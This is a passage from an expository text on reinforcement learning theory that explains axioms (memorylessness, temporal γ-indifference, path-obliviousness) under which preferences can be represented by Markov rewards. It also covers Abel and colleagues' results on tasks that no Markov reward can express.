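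The indifference means that a 1/2 chance of getting both t and τ, and otherwise nothing, is as good as getting just one of them, each with probability 1/2. If t is "long" and τ is the lucky ending worth 8, a person with a multiplier of 1 values each option at 5.5. With a multiplier of 1/2, getting both is worth only 7, so the person values the first option at 3.5 and the second at 5.5.

A courier who only wants to minimize expected total driving time has additive preferences. Twelve minutes already spent driving add twelve minutes to the total for every possible continuation, so they don't affect the trade-offs between continuations.

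A hiker may have memoryless preferences that are not additive. Suppose the hiker can reach a summit by cable car or on foot, and can then watch the sunset or have lunch. The ride is worth 2 and the climb 1. The sunset is worth 3 and lunch 2.5, but climbing on foot doubles the value of whatever follows.

| Way up | Then sunset | Then lunch |
|---|---|---|
| On foot (1, multiplier 2) | 7 | 6 |
| Cable car (2, multiplier 1) | 5 | 4.5 |

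The hiker prefers the sunset to lunch after either the climb or the cable car, as memorylessness requires. The cable car on its own is also better than the climb on its own. Yet climbing and then having lunch is better than taking the cable car and then watching the sunset, 6 against 5. This could not happen if the preferences were additive, because combining the better option at each step would then always give the better outcome.

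Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh also give a simpler test, which Meyer had used for sequences of numbers. Memoryless preferences are additive if swapping the continuations of two equally likely pasts makes no difference. The hiker's preferences fail this test, because an even chance of "foot, sunset" or "cable car, lunch" is worth 5.75, but an even chance of "foot, lunch" or "cable car, sunset" is worth 5.5.

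The usual discounted return uses the same multiplier γ for every transition, so it satisfies memorylessness but not additivity. Bowling and colleagues cover both the discounted and the additive case with one axiom, temporal γ-indifference. Alternatively, a designer can keep a multiplier of 1 and build discounting into the environment by ending the task with probability 1 − γ after each step. With γ = 0.9, the agent has a 90 percent chance of continuing after each step, so the expected reward from later steps shrinks exactly as it would under discounting.

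### Path-obliviousness

In some tasks only the result matters. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh mention chess, freestyle swimming and tennis, and contrast them with gymnastics, figure skating and diving, in which the way an athlete performs matters too. Their axiom for tasks of the first kind is path-obliviousness. Suppose that L and M both start in state s, while L′ and M′ both start in another state. Suppose also that L′ leads to the same final states as L with the same probabilities, and likewise for M′ and M. Then

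pL + (1 − p)N ≿ pM + (1 − p)K

must hold exactly when it holds with L′ and M′ in place of L and M.

The axiom implies that two fragments with the same start and the same end are equally good. To see this, let L and M′ both be the first fragment, let M and L′ both be the second, and let N and K be equal. Then, by the axiom, the first is at least as good as the second exactly when the second is at least as good as the first. Since at least one of these must be true, both are.

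Path-obliviousness implies additivity, so a sum of rewards exists, and it takes a special form. If some state s₀ can lead to every other state, there is a potential φ such that every fragment from s to s′ has the utility

u(ζ) = φ(s′) − φ(s)

Set φ(s₀) = 0 and let φ(s) be the utility of any route from s₀ to s, since all such routes have the same utility. A route to s followed by a path ζ from s to s′ is a route to s′, so φ(s) + u(ζ) = φ(s′). The potential φ is unique up to scale and shift, and the shift cancels in the rewards.

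A chess player who cares only about the result could give won positions a potential of 1, lost positions −1 and all others 0. Then only the move that decides the game has a nonzero reward. A penalty for each move would violate path-obliviousness, because a long route to a position would be worse than a short one. For the same reason, a swimming race fits the axiom only if the state includes the elapsed time.

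The formula resembles potential shaping of a zero reward with γ = 1. But shaping requires all terminal states to have potential 0, whereas the chess player's goal is defined by their different potentials. The small MDP also fits the formula if each trajectory has its own End state, with potentials of 5, 11 and 0, and S and M have potential 0. If "short" and the unlucky route ended in the same state, the formula would make them equally good, but their returns are 5 and 0.

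### Why only the scale remains free

Preferences over lotteries of fragments rule out potential shaping, which preferences over lotteries of complete trajectories allow. The uniqueness theorem allows u to become au + b, but the empty fragment must keep a utility of 0, so b = 0. Since each reward is the utility of a one-step fragment, r(t) = u(t), the rewards can change only by being multiplied by the same a. The exception is transitions that can never happen, which may still have arbitrary rewards.

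The table shows how four changes to the original small MDP affect fragments that start in S, with γ = 1.

| Fragment | Original | Φ(M) = 6 | Φ(S) = −2 | −1 per step | Doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "Long", stopping at M | 0 | 6 | 2 | −1 | 0 |
| "Short" | 5 | 5 | 7 | 4 | 10 |
| "Long", lucky | 11 | 11 | 13 | 9 | 22 |
| "Long", unlucky | 0 | 0 | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Both kinds of shaping preserve every preference over lotteries of the three complete trajectories. But with Φ(M) = 6, stopping at M becomes better than "short". With Φ(S) = −2, every nonempty fragment gains 2 and the empty one gains nothing, so the unlucky trajectory becomes better than the empty fragment. The step cost makes stopping at M worse than the empty fragment, although they were equally good before. Only doubling the rewards preserves all the preferences.

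Shaping has these effects because the end term γⁿΦ(sₙ) vanishes from the return of a complete trajectory but remains in the return of a fragment that stops at M. The empty fragment starts and ends in the same state, so its end term cancels the start term −Φ(s₀).

Adding a constant to every reward can change preferences even in endless discounted tasks, once those preferences also cover fragments of different lengths. With γ = 0.9, adding 1 to every reward raises the return of every endless trajectory by 10, a two-step fragment by 1.9 and a one-step fragment by 1, but leaves the return of the empty fragment unchanged.

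Preferences over fragments give meaning to the signs and ratios of rewards, which have none when preferences cover only complete trajectories. A transition has a negative reward exactly when it is worse than the empty fragment. In the original MDP, "short" has a reward of 5 and the lucky step from M has a reward of 11, so "short" is as good as a 5/11 chance of the lucky step and a 6/11 chance of the empty fragment.

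A designer can find these rewards without asking about fragments that start in M. Under additivity, the utility of the lucky step is the utility of "long, lucky" minus the utility of "long", or 11 − 0 = 11. If "long" alone instead had utility 3, the lucky step would have utility 8. The comparison with stopping at M therefore determines how the total of 11 divides between the two steps.

A ranking of fragments sometimes fixes the ratios of the rewards even without lotteries. Skalse and colleagues describe an MDP with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. With γ = 0.9, taking the first action twice returns 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, the same as taking the second once. No other ratio of rewards would preserve this tie. In other MDPs, the ranking fixes little more than the signs and order of the rewards, so measuring them requires lotteries.

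The uniqueness result also depends on treating the empty fragments in different states as equally good. Someone who would rather be in M than in S, even if nothing happened afterward, could not express this preference as a sum of rewards, because both empty fragments have a return of zero.

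## The five axioms behind the reward hypothesis

Memorylessness and additivity are conditions on preferences over fragments, but the reward hypothesis is about goals in general. Bowling and colleagues connect the two by defining what a goal is and when a reward captures it. They then add one axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to the four vNM axioms and prove that all five hold if and only if some Markov reward captures the goal.

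### From goals to rankings of policies

Their model is more general than an MDP. At each step the agent receives an observation o and takes an action a, and the pair (o, a) is one transition. A history is a finite sequence of transitions and corresponds to a fragment. Both the next observation and the agent's next action may depend on the whole history.

A goal is a preference relation over lotteries of histories. It covers every sequence of transitions, even those the environment can never produce. In the small MDP, for example, a person would need preferences about taking "long" twice in a row. Because the goal covers every sequence, a reward that represents it is correct in every environment. Bowling and colleagues start from histories rather than policies partly because a goal that specifies the desired policy leaves an intelligent agent very little to work out.

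Preferences over policies follow from preferences over histories. In a given environment, each policy π produces a lottery Dₙ(π) over histories of n transitions. One policy is at least as good as another if there is some length N from which its lottery is always at least as good. Rewards rank policies in the same way. Each transition t has a reward r(t) and a discount γ(t) between 0 and 1, and the expected return after n transitions is

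Vₙ(π) = E[r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃) + …]

with n terms in the sum. A policy is at least as good as another if its Vₙ is at least as high from some length onward. The reward hypothesis holds for a goal if some r and γ rank all policies exactly as the goal does.

Because the discount can vary, this definition covers several standard kinds of task. A constant discount below 1 gives the usual discounted return, and a discount of 1 everywhere gives the total reward. A discount of 0 ends an episode, because no later reward counts.

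The small MDP needs a minor change to fit this model. A transition (o, a) doesn't include the next state, so the agent can receive the reward for the lucky ending only after observing that ending. Let "short" have reward 5 and discount 0, and let the transition at the lucky ending have reward 11 and discount 0. All other transitions have reward 0 and discount 1.

| Expected return after | 1 transition | 2 transitions | 3 or more |
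|---|---|---|---|
| Always short | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Always long | 0 | 0 | 5.5 |

Going short is ahead for two transitions, but going long is ahead from the third onward, so going long is the better policy.

The preferences may belong to the agent or to someone else. Bowling and colleagues call goals subjective when the histories consist of the agent's own observations and actions, so that the agent can compute the reward itself. With objective goals, the histories consist of a designer's observations, and the designer sends the agent a reward. The theorem applies in both cases, but the designer may observe more than the agent. For example, a designer whose observations include a record of the knock can correctly reward the robot that should open a door only after knocking, even though the robot can't compute that reward from its latest transition.

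In their version of objective goals, the designer discounts each reward before sending it, and the agent only adds up what it receives. The same event therefore yields less reward if it comes later. With a constant discount of 0.8, an event worth 10 yields 10 at the first step, 8 at the second and 6.4 at the third, so the designer has to keep track of the accumulated discount.

### Temporal γ-indifference

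Suppose a person prefers lottery A to lottery B, and consider what happens to that preference if a transition t must come first. Under discounting, the difference between A and B shrinks by the factor γ(t):

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t)[u(A) − u(B)]

The claim that one thing is better than another by α times as much as a third is better than a fourth can be written as an indifference between two mixtures, as shown earlier. Applying this to the equation above, with γ(t) as α, gives

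w(t·A) + (1 − w)B ∼ w(t·B) + (1 − w)A

where w = 1/(1 + γ(t)).

Temporal γ-indifference requires this for every transition t and all lotteries A and B. Preferences satisfy the axiom if some function γ, with values between 0 and 1, makes all these indifferences true.

When γ(t) = 1, all the weights are 1/2. Suppose a fair coin decides whether a person attends a concert or a lecture, and the person must choose in advance which event would start with an hour's wait. The chance of waiting is 1/2 either way. Someone with γ = 1 for the wait doesn't care which event it delays, even if they like the concert far more. With γ below 1, the person would rather delay the lecture, because waiting reduces the value of what follows and the concert has more value to lose. With γ = 0, nothing after the wait matters, so "wait, concert" and "wait, lecture" are equally good.

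### The Markov Reward Theorem

The theorem concerns preferences over lotteries of histories. They satisfy the vNM axioms and temporal γ-indifference if and only if there are a reward r and a discount γ with values in [0, 1] such that the function defined by u(empty) = 0 and

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

represents them by its expected value. The reward is unique up to a positive scale, and γ is the function in the axiom.

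To prove that the axioms imply the formula, take a vNM utility function and shift it so that the empty history has a utility of 0. Define r(t) = u(t). Now let A be any history h and let B be the empty history. In terms of utilities, multiplied by 1 + γ(t), the indifference becomes

u(t·h) + γ(t) × 0 = u(t) + γ(t)u(h)

which is the formula. For the converse, any u that obeys the formula gives u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) = r(t), and the right side doesn't depend on h. Two histories h and k therefore satisfy

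u(t·h) − γ(t)u(h) = u(t·k) − γ(t)u(k)

Moving the negative terms to the other side of the equation and dividing by 1 + γ(t) recovers the indifference. The indifference extends from histories to lotteries because a lottery's expected utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its histories.

Applying the formula repeatedly shows that the utility of a history is its return. The expected utility of Dₙ(π) is then Vₙ(π), so the goal and the reward order every pair of policies the same way at every length.

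The proof is short because the axiom, temporal γ-indifference, already contains most of the conclusion. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh derived a similar formula from memorylessness, which is easier to judge on its own because it involves only preferences and no numbers. To check temporal γ-indifference, a person must first find a value of γ for each transition.

### Recovering rewards and discounts from choices

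Solving the formula for the discount gives

γ(t) = (u(t·h) − u(t)) / u(h)

for any history h whose utility is not zero. If u(t) = 2, u(h) = 5 and u(t·h) = 6, then γ(t) = (6 − 2)/5 = 0.8.

Two break-even probabilities are enough to find this number. With these utilities, a person is indifferent between t for certain and a 2/5 chance of h, and between h for certain and a 5/6 chance of t·h, with the empty history as the other outcome in both gambles. So t is worth 0.4 times as much as h, and t·h is worth 1.2 times as much as h. The difference is 0.8 times the worth of h, so the number is 0.8 whatever the scale of u.

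Every other history must give the same discount of 0.8. If k has a utility of −10, then t·k must have a utility of 2 + 0.8 × (−10) = −6. If the person's choices imply a utility of −7 instead, the discount for this history is 0.9, so no Markov reward represents the preferences.

Bowling and colleagues turn this into an algorithm for preferences that are known to satisfy the axioms. It considers only the empty history, each transition t and each transition repeated once, t·t. It sorts these from worst to best and finds a break-even probability for each one against a gamble on the best and the worst. After a shift that gives the empty history a utility of 0, the reward is r(t) = u(t). Since u(t·t) = r(t) + γ(t)r(t), the discount is

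γ(t) = u(t·t)/u(t) − 1

For m transitions, the number of comparisons needed for sorting grows roughly as m log m, and the number needed to find the break-even probabilities grows in proportion to m. With 10 observations and 10 actions, there are 100 transitions and about 200 histories to evaluate. Sorting the histories takes around 1,500 comparisons, and locating each history's break-even probability to within 0.001 takes about 10 more, for a total of about 3,500.

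The printed algorithm needs two corrections. Its search for a break-even probability starts with a probability of 1 on the worst history and multiplies this by 3/2 if the history being valued is better than the gamble, which gives an impossible probability of 1.5. Bisection, which halves the remaining range after each answer, avoids this problem. The formula for the discount also fails for any transition with a reward of 0, such as "long", because it divides 0 by 0. The discount for these transitions can be calculated from another history. If the lucky ending is worth 11 on its own and still 11 after "long", the discount for "long" is 11/11 = 1.

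### Multipliers of zero and above one

Bowling and colleagues prove that, given the vNM axioms, their fifth axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ(t) can be any nonnegative number. But the discount in the Markov Reward Theorem cannot exceed 1, so the theorem excludes some memoryless preferences, such as those of the hiker for whom climbing on foot doubles the value of whatever follows.

Capping the multiplier at 1 means that someone who has to attach t to one of two equally likely histories must never prefer to attach it to the better one. The hiker does prefer this, since the climb adds more value to a sunset than to lunch. Neither the vNM axioms nor memorylessness forbids this preference. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) likewise allows any positive multiplier, and points out that standard reinforcement learning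 is more restrictive than the vNM axioms and dynamic consistency require.

The equivalence fails when γ(t) = 0. Temporal γ-indifference then makes t·A and t·B equally good for all A and B. But memorylessness requires t·A to be strictly better than t·B whenever A is strictly better than B, so both axioms can hold only for someone who is indifferent between all histories. Bowling and colleagues assume in their proof that γ(t) is positive, although their statement of the result includes zero. The zero case matters because they use a discount of 0 to end episodes.

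Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman solve the problem in *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) by rewriting the memorylessness axiom. For each event, they require that putting it first either preserves every preference between continuations or makes all continuations equally good. Events of the second kind are terminal, and are exactly those with a multiplier of zero. In the small MDP, "short" and the lucky ending are terminal in this sense. With this change, the equivalence holds for all nonnegative multipliers.

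A single discount for all transitions requires a stronger axiom. Shakerinava and colleagues strengthen theirs by using the same γ in every indifference. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axiom to preferences over distributions of returns and allows the factor α by which preferences shrink to differ from the discount γ. For example, if returns are never negative and a person values a return G at G², multiplying all returns by γ = 0.9 multiplies all utilities by α = 0.81.

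### Testing the "if and only if"

In their conclusion, Bowling and colleagues write that, under their assumptions, the reward hypothesis for Markov rewards holds if and only if the five axioms do. Abel and Ho restate the result in the same form, for preferences over policies. The proof above establishes the "if" part, but the "only if" part is too strong, as we can show with an example that is not in Bowling and colleagues' paper.

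Policies are always compared at equal lengths, Dₙ(π₁) against Dₙ(π₂). Preferences between histories of different lengths therefore have no effect on the ranking of policies, but the five axioms restrict them anyway. Take any Markov reward with return G and consider a person whose utility for a history h of n transitions is

u(h) = G(h) + n²

At length n, every policy gains the same n², so this person ranks all policies exactly as the reward does, in every environment. The reward hypothesis therefore holds for this goal under Bowling and colleagues' definition. The goal also satisfies the vNM axioms, since the person maximizes the expected value of u.

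But it violates temporal γ-indifference. Suppose there are two transitions, "work" with a reward of 1 and "rest" with a reward of 0, and no discounting. Resting once, twice and three times in a row has utilities of 1, 4 and 9. Comparing one further rest with none gives a discount for "rest" of (4 − 1)/1 = 3, but comparing two further rests with none gives (9 − 1)/4 = 2. No single value of γ fits both, even if γ can exceed 1.

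The same happens for any choice of rewards and discounts in G. In long histories n² is far larger than G(h), and adding one transition barely changes it in proportion, so only a factor of 1 could satisfy the axiom. But a factor of 1 would require

(1 − γ(t))G(h) = 2n

for every transition t and every history h of n transitions. This is impossible if any γ(t) is 1, because the left side is then zero. If every γ(t) is below 1, returns are bounded, while the right side grows without limit.

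The other axioms can also fail without ruling out a Markov reward. For example, someone who refuses to compare a two-step history with a five-step one violates Completeness but can still rank policies by a Markov reward.

The example does not affect the Markov Reward Theorem, because the theorem concerns preferences over all lotteries of histories, including those that mix lengths. It affects only the step from the theorem to policies. The five axioms guarantee that a Markov reward ranks policies correctly, but such a reward may also exist when some of them fail. *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) correctly concludes that an objective that Markov rewards cannot express must violate at least one of the axioms.

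The uniqueness of the reward also depends on comparing histories of different lengths. If the discount is constant, adding 1 to every reward raises Vₙ by the same amount for every policy, so the policy ranking alone doesn't rule out this change. The step cost in the earlier small MDP changed the ranking only because the cost stopped when the episode ended.

### Ranking behavior that never ends

Comparing policies "from some length onward" lets us rank them even when their total rewards are infinite. Suppose one policy earns 1 per step, while another earns 0.9 per step plus a bonus of 50 at the start. Both totals grow without limit, but the first policy is ahead at every length above 500. Bowling and colleagues prove that a policy with a higher average reward is always ahead of one with a lower average from some length onward.

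Some pairs of policies remain unranked, however. Jonsson (2017), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Markov Decision Problems*, describes an agent that makes one choice and then alternates between two states forever, whatever it does. One option gives the rewards 2, 0, 2, 0, … and the other gives c, 2, 0, 2, 0, …. For c = 1, the running totals are:

| Number of transitions | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
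| Starting with 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| Starting with 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 7 |

The lead changes at every step, so neither policy is at least as good as the other from any length onward. The same is true for every c between 0 and 2. A person can therefore have complete preferences over lotteries of histories but incomplete preferences over policies. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the reward and the goal leave the same pairs of policies unranked. But here no policy is at least as good as all the others.

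Other criteria can compare the two policies. They are equally good by average reward per step, but they would be even if c were a million, because this criterion ignores any finite number of rewards. Average overtaking, a more sensitive criterion, averages the lead over time. The lead of the policy that starts with 2 alternates between 2 − c and −c, which averages 1 − c, so this policy is better if c is below 1 and worse if c is above 1.

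Jonsson gives a reason to prefer average overtaking when there is no discounting. He considers rankings of reward sequences that satisfy five conditions, including Koopmans's stationarity and indifference to swapping the rewards of two periods. If a policy is best under such a ranking among policies that choose actions by the current state alone, it is also best among them by average overtaking. However, Jonsson cites a proof that no one can explicitly define a ranking of all infinite sequences of zeros and ones that counts every improvement and treats all periods equally.

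Eventual preference also differs from the usual discounted objective in some cases where both apply. With γ = 1/2, a policy that earns 2 at once and nothing afterward has a return of 2 at every length. A policy that earns 1 at every step has returns of 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, which approach 2 but never reach it. Over an infinite future both discounted returns equal 2, so the usual objective treats the policies as equally good. Under eventual preference the first is better, because its return is higher at every finite length. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh use the limit instead, which gives a tie here but leaves unranked any policies whose returns have no limit.

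Even when every pair of policies is ranked, there may be no best policy. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example in which an agent can claim a prize once, and the prize is worth 1 − 1/t at step t. Without discounting, waiting one more step is always better, but waiting forever earns nothing. With a discount factor of 0.99, steps 10 and 11 tie as the best times to claim it. The prize's value depends on the time, so it is a Markov reward only if the agent's observations include a clock.

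### Objections and replies

Bowling and colleagues trace known counterexamples to the reward hypothesis to violations of their assumptions and axioms. They conclude, for instance, that preferring one of two policies with identical behavior violates their assumption about policies, that constraints can violate Independence and Continuity, and that penalizing variance can violate temporal γ-indifference. This leaves open whether a reasonable goal has to satisfy the axioms.

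Psychologists such as Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky have documented many ways people's choices depart from expected utility theory. Bowling and colleagues reply that having a goal is different from pursuing it well, so irrational behavior doesn't show that the underlying goal is irrational. This reply fairly defends the theorem, which assumes goals that people can express rationally. It is less helpful for inferring a person's reward function from their choices, because those choices are then the only evidence about the goal.

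Bowling and colleagues also defend a weaker principle than Independence, which they call sequential consistency. If one continuation of a possible history is better than another, it should still be better once that history has happened. People are often inconsistent over time, as when someone plans to wait an extra day for a larger sum but takes the smaller one when the day arrives. Bowling and colleagues think one could reject Independence, but that sequential consistency would be much harder to reject. However, sequential consistency does not imply Independence, so this argument supports only part of what the theorem needs.

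Completeness raises a different problem, which concerns goals themselves rather than mistakes in pursuing them. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that things are comparable only in some respect. A stick cannot simply be greater than a billiard ball, but it can be greater in length or mass. Similarly, it may be unclear how to measure a walk on the beach and a breakfast on the same scale. A reward function has to assign numbers to both, which fixes exactly how much each is worth relative to the other. Equal numbers would mean indifference between the two, not that they can't be compared.

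The economist Robert Aumann also criticized Completeness for demanding too much of the person who holds the preferences, and in 1962 he developed a utility theory without it. A designer may have to settle a comparison because the agent has to act, but the designer is then choosing a rate of exchange rather than discovering an existing preference.

Bowling and colleagues assume that preferring a policy means eventually always preferring its outcomes, and that a reward expresses this preference when it orders policies in the same way. Abel and Ho regard this as a natural choice, but only one of several. It allows preferences to go back and forth for arbitrarily long before they settle, which would be unacceptable to someone who needs results by a deadline, unless the preferences over histories already account for it. Other assumptions would allow other goals. Abel and Ho mention work on keeping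 a return within a given range. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* makes this possible by letting the agent track the reward it has accumulated so far.

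## Rankings of policies and trajectories that no Markov reward expresses

The five axioms concern preferences over every conceivable history. A designer often cares only about which behavior is acceptable in a single environment. Abel and colleagues studied this case with a thought experiment in which Alice must convey a task to Bob, a learning agent, by choosing a Markov reward. She cannot change the states, actions, transition probabilities or discount factor. Abel and colleagues proved that for some tasks no Markov reward works.

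### What it means to realize a task

Alice can describe her task in three ways. In the first two, policies are deterministic, meaning they choose one fixed action in each state.

- **Set of acceptable policies.** A reward realizes the set if all acceptable policies have the same expected return from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. A weaker version lets the acceptable policies differ, as long as each of them beats every unacceptable one.
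- **Partial order on policies.** Alice says of some pairs of policies which is better, or that they are equally good. A reward realizes the order if the expected returns agree with every comparison she made.
- **Partial order on trajectories.** Alice compares trajectories of N steps, and the reward must give them returns in the same order. She could ask Bob to reach a goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, a subgoal within twenty.

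If Alice accepts only one deterministic policy, and doesn't care what Bob would do in states he never visits, she can always express this with a reward of 1 for the action the policy chooses in each state and 0 for every other action. Bob then earns 1 at every step by following the policy, and less if he departs from it. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards to Express Multi-Objective, Risk-Sensitive, and Modal Tasks*, therefore call the question trivial when a task is just a desired policy. Alice also has to know the policy already, which leaves Bob little to discover. Markov rewards can fall short when she accepts several policies or ranks them.

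### Opposite actions

Suppose the agent goes through the small MDP twice, with γ = 1. After the first run it moves to S₂, a copy of S, and chooses between "short" and "long" again. The designer wants to test both routes, so the agent should take each once, in either order.

Let a₁ and b₁ be the expected returns of going short and going long in the first run, and a₂ and b₂ those in the second.

| Policy | Expected return | With the original rewards | Acceptable? |
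|---|---|---|---|
| Short, then short | a₁ + a₂ | 10 | No |
| Short, then long | a₁ + b₂ | 10.5 | Yes |
| Long, then short | b₁ + a₂ | 10.5 | Yes |
| Long, then long | b₁ + b₂ | 11 | No |

The two acceptable policies have a total return of a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂, and so do the two unacceptable ones. If both acceptable policies are optimal with a return of V, the returns of the unacceptable ones must add up to 2V. Neither can exceed V, so both equal V and all four policies are optimal. The weaker version of the task fails too, because the two pairs have the same average return, so the better unacceptable policy is always at least as good as the worse acceptable one.

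The same conclusion holds when actions affect which state comes next. An optimal policy takes an optimal action in every state it visits. If two optimal policies visit the same two states and act differently in both, then each policy's action is optimal in each state, so any policy that combines them is also optimal. Abel and colleagues' own version has two states and two actions, and they point out that no choice of transition probabilities or discount factor makes the task expressible. They also mention a more natural task of this kind, in which an agent on a grid may move in any direction but must always move in the same one.

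If the designer only wants the agent to go long at most once, a reward can realize the task in the weaker sense but not in the strict one. Three policies are then acceptable, and the strict sense requires them to have the same return. But the returns of "short, then short" and "long, then long" add up to the same total as those of the other two policies, so "long, then long" would have that return as well. A reward of 1 for each "short" realizes the task in the weaker sense, with returns of 2, 1 and 1 for the acceptable policies and 0 for the other.

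Bowling and colleagues trace the opposite-actions example to a violation of temporal γ-indifference. In the two-run problem, the designer prefers "long" to "short" in the second run if the agent went short in the first, and the reverse if it went long. Under the axiom, putting a first run t before both options multiplies the difference between them by γ(t). Since γ(t) is never negative, the designer cannot prefer "long" after one first run and "short" after another. Bowling and colleagues' argument considers only one first run, which is not enough to show a violation, because a designer who always prefers "long" in the second run would also prefer it after the agent went short.

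Markov rewards cannot express Abel and colleagues' other example for a different reason. Suppose M had two actions, "go" and "wait", and Alice accepted only the policy that chooses "short" in S and "go" in M. An agent that chooses "short" never reaches M, so replacing "go" with "wait" does not change what happens, and every reward gives the two policies the same return. Bowling and colleagues call this the steady-state type of counterexample. It violates their assumption that preferences over policies depend only on the histories the policies produce. Alice loses nothing by accepting both policies, but the designer who wants to test both routes has a sensible goal that a Markov reward cannot express.

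### Finding a reward or proving that none exists

Abel and colleagues also showed how to decide whether a given task is expressible. A policy's expected return is a sum of rewards weighted by its occupancy measure. Once the occupancy measures are known, each requirement that one policy have a higher expected return than another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a quantity subject to such inequalities, can then find suitable rewards if any exist.

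For a set of acceptable policies, the program has one more unknown, a margin ε, which it maximizes. It requires all acceptable policies to have the same return and certain unacceptable ones to have a return at least ε lower. The rewards must be bounded, say between −1 and 1, because otherwise doubling them would double ε. If the largest ε is positive, the program has found a suitable reward, and otherwise none exists.

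In the two-run problem, the constraints are

a₁ + a₂ + ε ≤ V and b₁ + b₂ + ε ≤ V

where V is the common return of the acceptable policies. Adding them gives 2V + 2ε ≤ 2V, so ε cannot be positive, and the program correctly reports that the task is inexpressible.

Comparing the acceptable policies with all others would take too long. With 10 states and 4 actions there are 4¹⁰ deterministic policies, more than a million. The program uses only the "fringe", the unacceptable policies that differ from an acceptable one in a single state. Each acceptable policy has at most 10 × 3 = 30 such neighbors. (The paper's bound of one neighbor per action leaves out the number of states, but the program stays small either way.)

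Comparing the acceptable policies only with the fringe is enough because an agent can turn any policy into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without ever lowering the expected return. Suppose the rewards give every acceptable policy a higher expected return than every fringe policy. A series of these changes that starts from an acceptable policy cannot leave the acceptable set, because it would first have to reach a fringe policy, which has a lower return. Some acceptable policy is therefore optimal. A series that leads from an unacceptable policy to this optimal one must pass through the fringe, so the unacceptable policy is no better than some fringe policy and is worse than every acceptable one.

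The programs for partial orders are simpler, with one constraint for each comparison Alice makes. All three run in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size. But the input includes Alice's list of policies or comparisons, and that list can be enormous.

The method also requires that rewards can be any real number. If Alice may use only 0 and 1, the problem for policy orders becomes NP-hard, so probably no efficient method solves every case. Abel and colleagues prove this by encoding logic puzzles as reward problems. Each true-or-false variable becomes a pair of final states and an action that leads to either one with equal probability. Alice ranks this action strictly between a guaranteed reward of 0 and a guaranteed reward of 1, so exactly one of the two states must have a reward of 1. Further comparisons encode the clauses of the puzzle, so finding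 the rewards would solve the puzzle.

### How common inexpressible tasks are

To find out whether such tasks are rare, Abel and colleagues generated random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and ran the linear program on them. A typical environment had four states and three actions, and therefore 81 deterministic policies, of which two were usually acceptable. Its transition probabilities were random and γ was 0.95. They varied the number of states and actions, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions, the number of acceptable policies and how much those policies differed from each other. Each data point used 200 random sets.

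In nearly all settings, some sets were inexpressible, though more were expressible in the weaker sense than in the strict one. The expressible fraction fell as the number of acceptable policies grew, and fell most strikingly as those policies became more different, which fits the opposite-actions example. Abel and colleagues warn that the trends may depend on their choice of environments. Random sets are also a poor guide to what people want, since few designers would accept two unrelated policies and reject the other 79.

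A second experiment used a 4-by-3 grid from a textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, with a goal, a fire and a wall. At each move, the agent slipped sideways with a probability of 0.35. Alice accepted two very cautious policies that never step toward the fire from a neighboring cell and rely on slips to get past it. Abel and colleagues trained agents with Q-learning, a standard algorithm, for 250 episodes of 10 steps and repeated this 50 times. With the reward from the linear program, the agents quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of 1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, their final policies were slightly further from the acceptable ones. The usual reward expresses a less cautious goal, so this difference doesn't show that it is worse. The designed reward also had an advantage because the linear program computed it from the acceptable policies.

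### Flat and parallel indifference surfaces

The linear programs work because expected return is linear in the occupancy measure, and this linearity also gives a picture of what Markov rewards can express. In the two-run problem, let q₁ and q₂ be the probabilities of going long in the first and second runs. Each policy is then a point in a square, and its expected return is

J = a₁(1 − q₁) + b₁q₁ + a₂(1 − q₂) + b₂q₂

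Policies with equal returns lie on a straight line, and the lines for different returns are parallel. The acceptable policies are at two opposite corners of the square and the unacceptable ones at the other two. Both diagonals have the same midpoint, so any such return function J has the same average over each pair.

In larger problems the lines become flat surfaces in the space of occupancy measures. A complete ranking of all policies, including random ones, has a Markov reward exactly when all policies tie or when the sets of equally good policies are parallel flat slices that get better in one direction. Ranking policies by expected profit divided by expected time gives flat slices, since all policies with a ratio of c satisfy profit = c × time. But the slope changes with c, so the slices aren't parallel and no Markov reward expresses the ranking.

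Taking each route once produces curved surfaces. Give a trajectory a utility of 1 if it includes both routes and 0 otherwise. The expected utility of a policy is its probability of success,

q₁(1 − q₂) + q₂(1 − q₁)

which contains the product q₁q₂, so the lines of equal utility are curves. This goal still has an ordinary von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function over complete trajectories and satisfies all four axioms there. It fails only because no reward for individual steps adds up to that utility.

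A Markov reward cannot express some differences that matter to the designer. An agent that tosses one coin at the start to choose between "short, then long" and "long, then short" always succeeds, while an agent that tosses a separate coin in each run succeeds half the time. Both methods use every action with the same probability, so their occupancy measures are equal and every Markov reward ranks them equally.

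Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, used this geometry to ask whether several rewards together can express sets of acceptable policies that a single reward cannot. Each reward has a minimum expected return, and a policy is acceptable if it meets all the minimums. In the two-run problem, one reward can be 1 for each "long" with a minimum of 0.5, and another can be −1 for each "long" with a minimum of −1.5. Going long once meets both minimums, but going long twice or never fails one. Each minimum cuts the square along a straight line, and the acceptable policies lie in the strip between the two lines.

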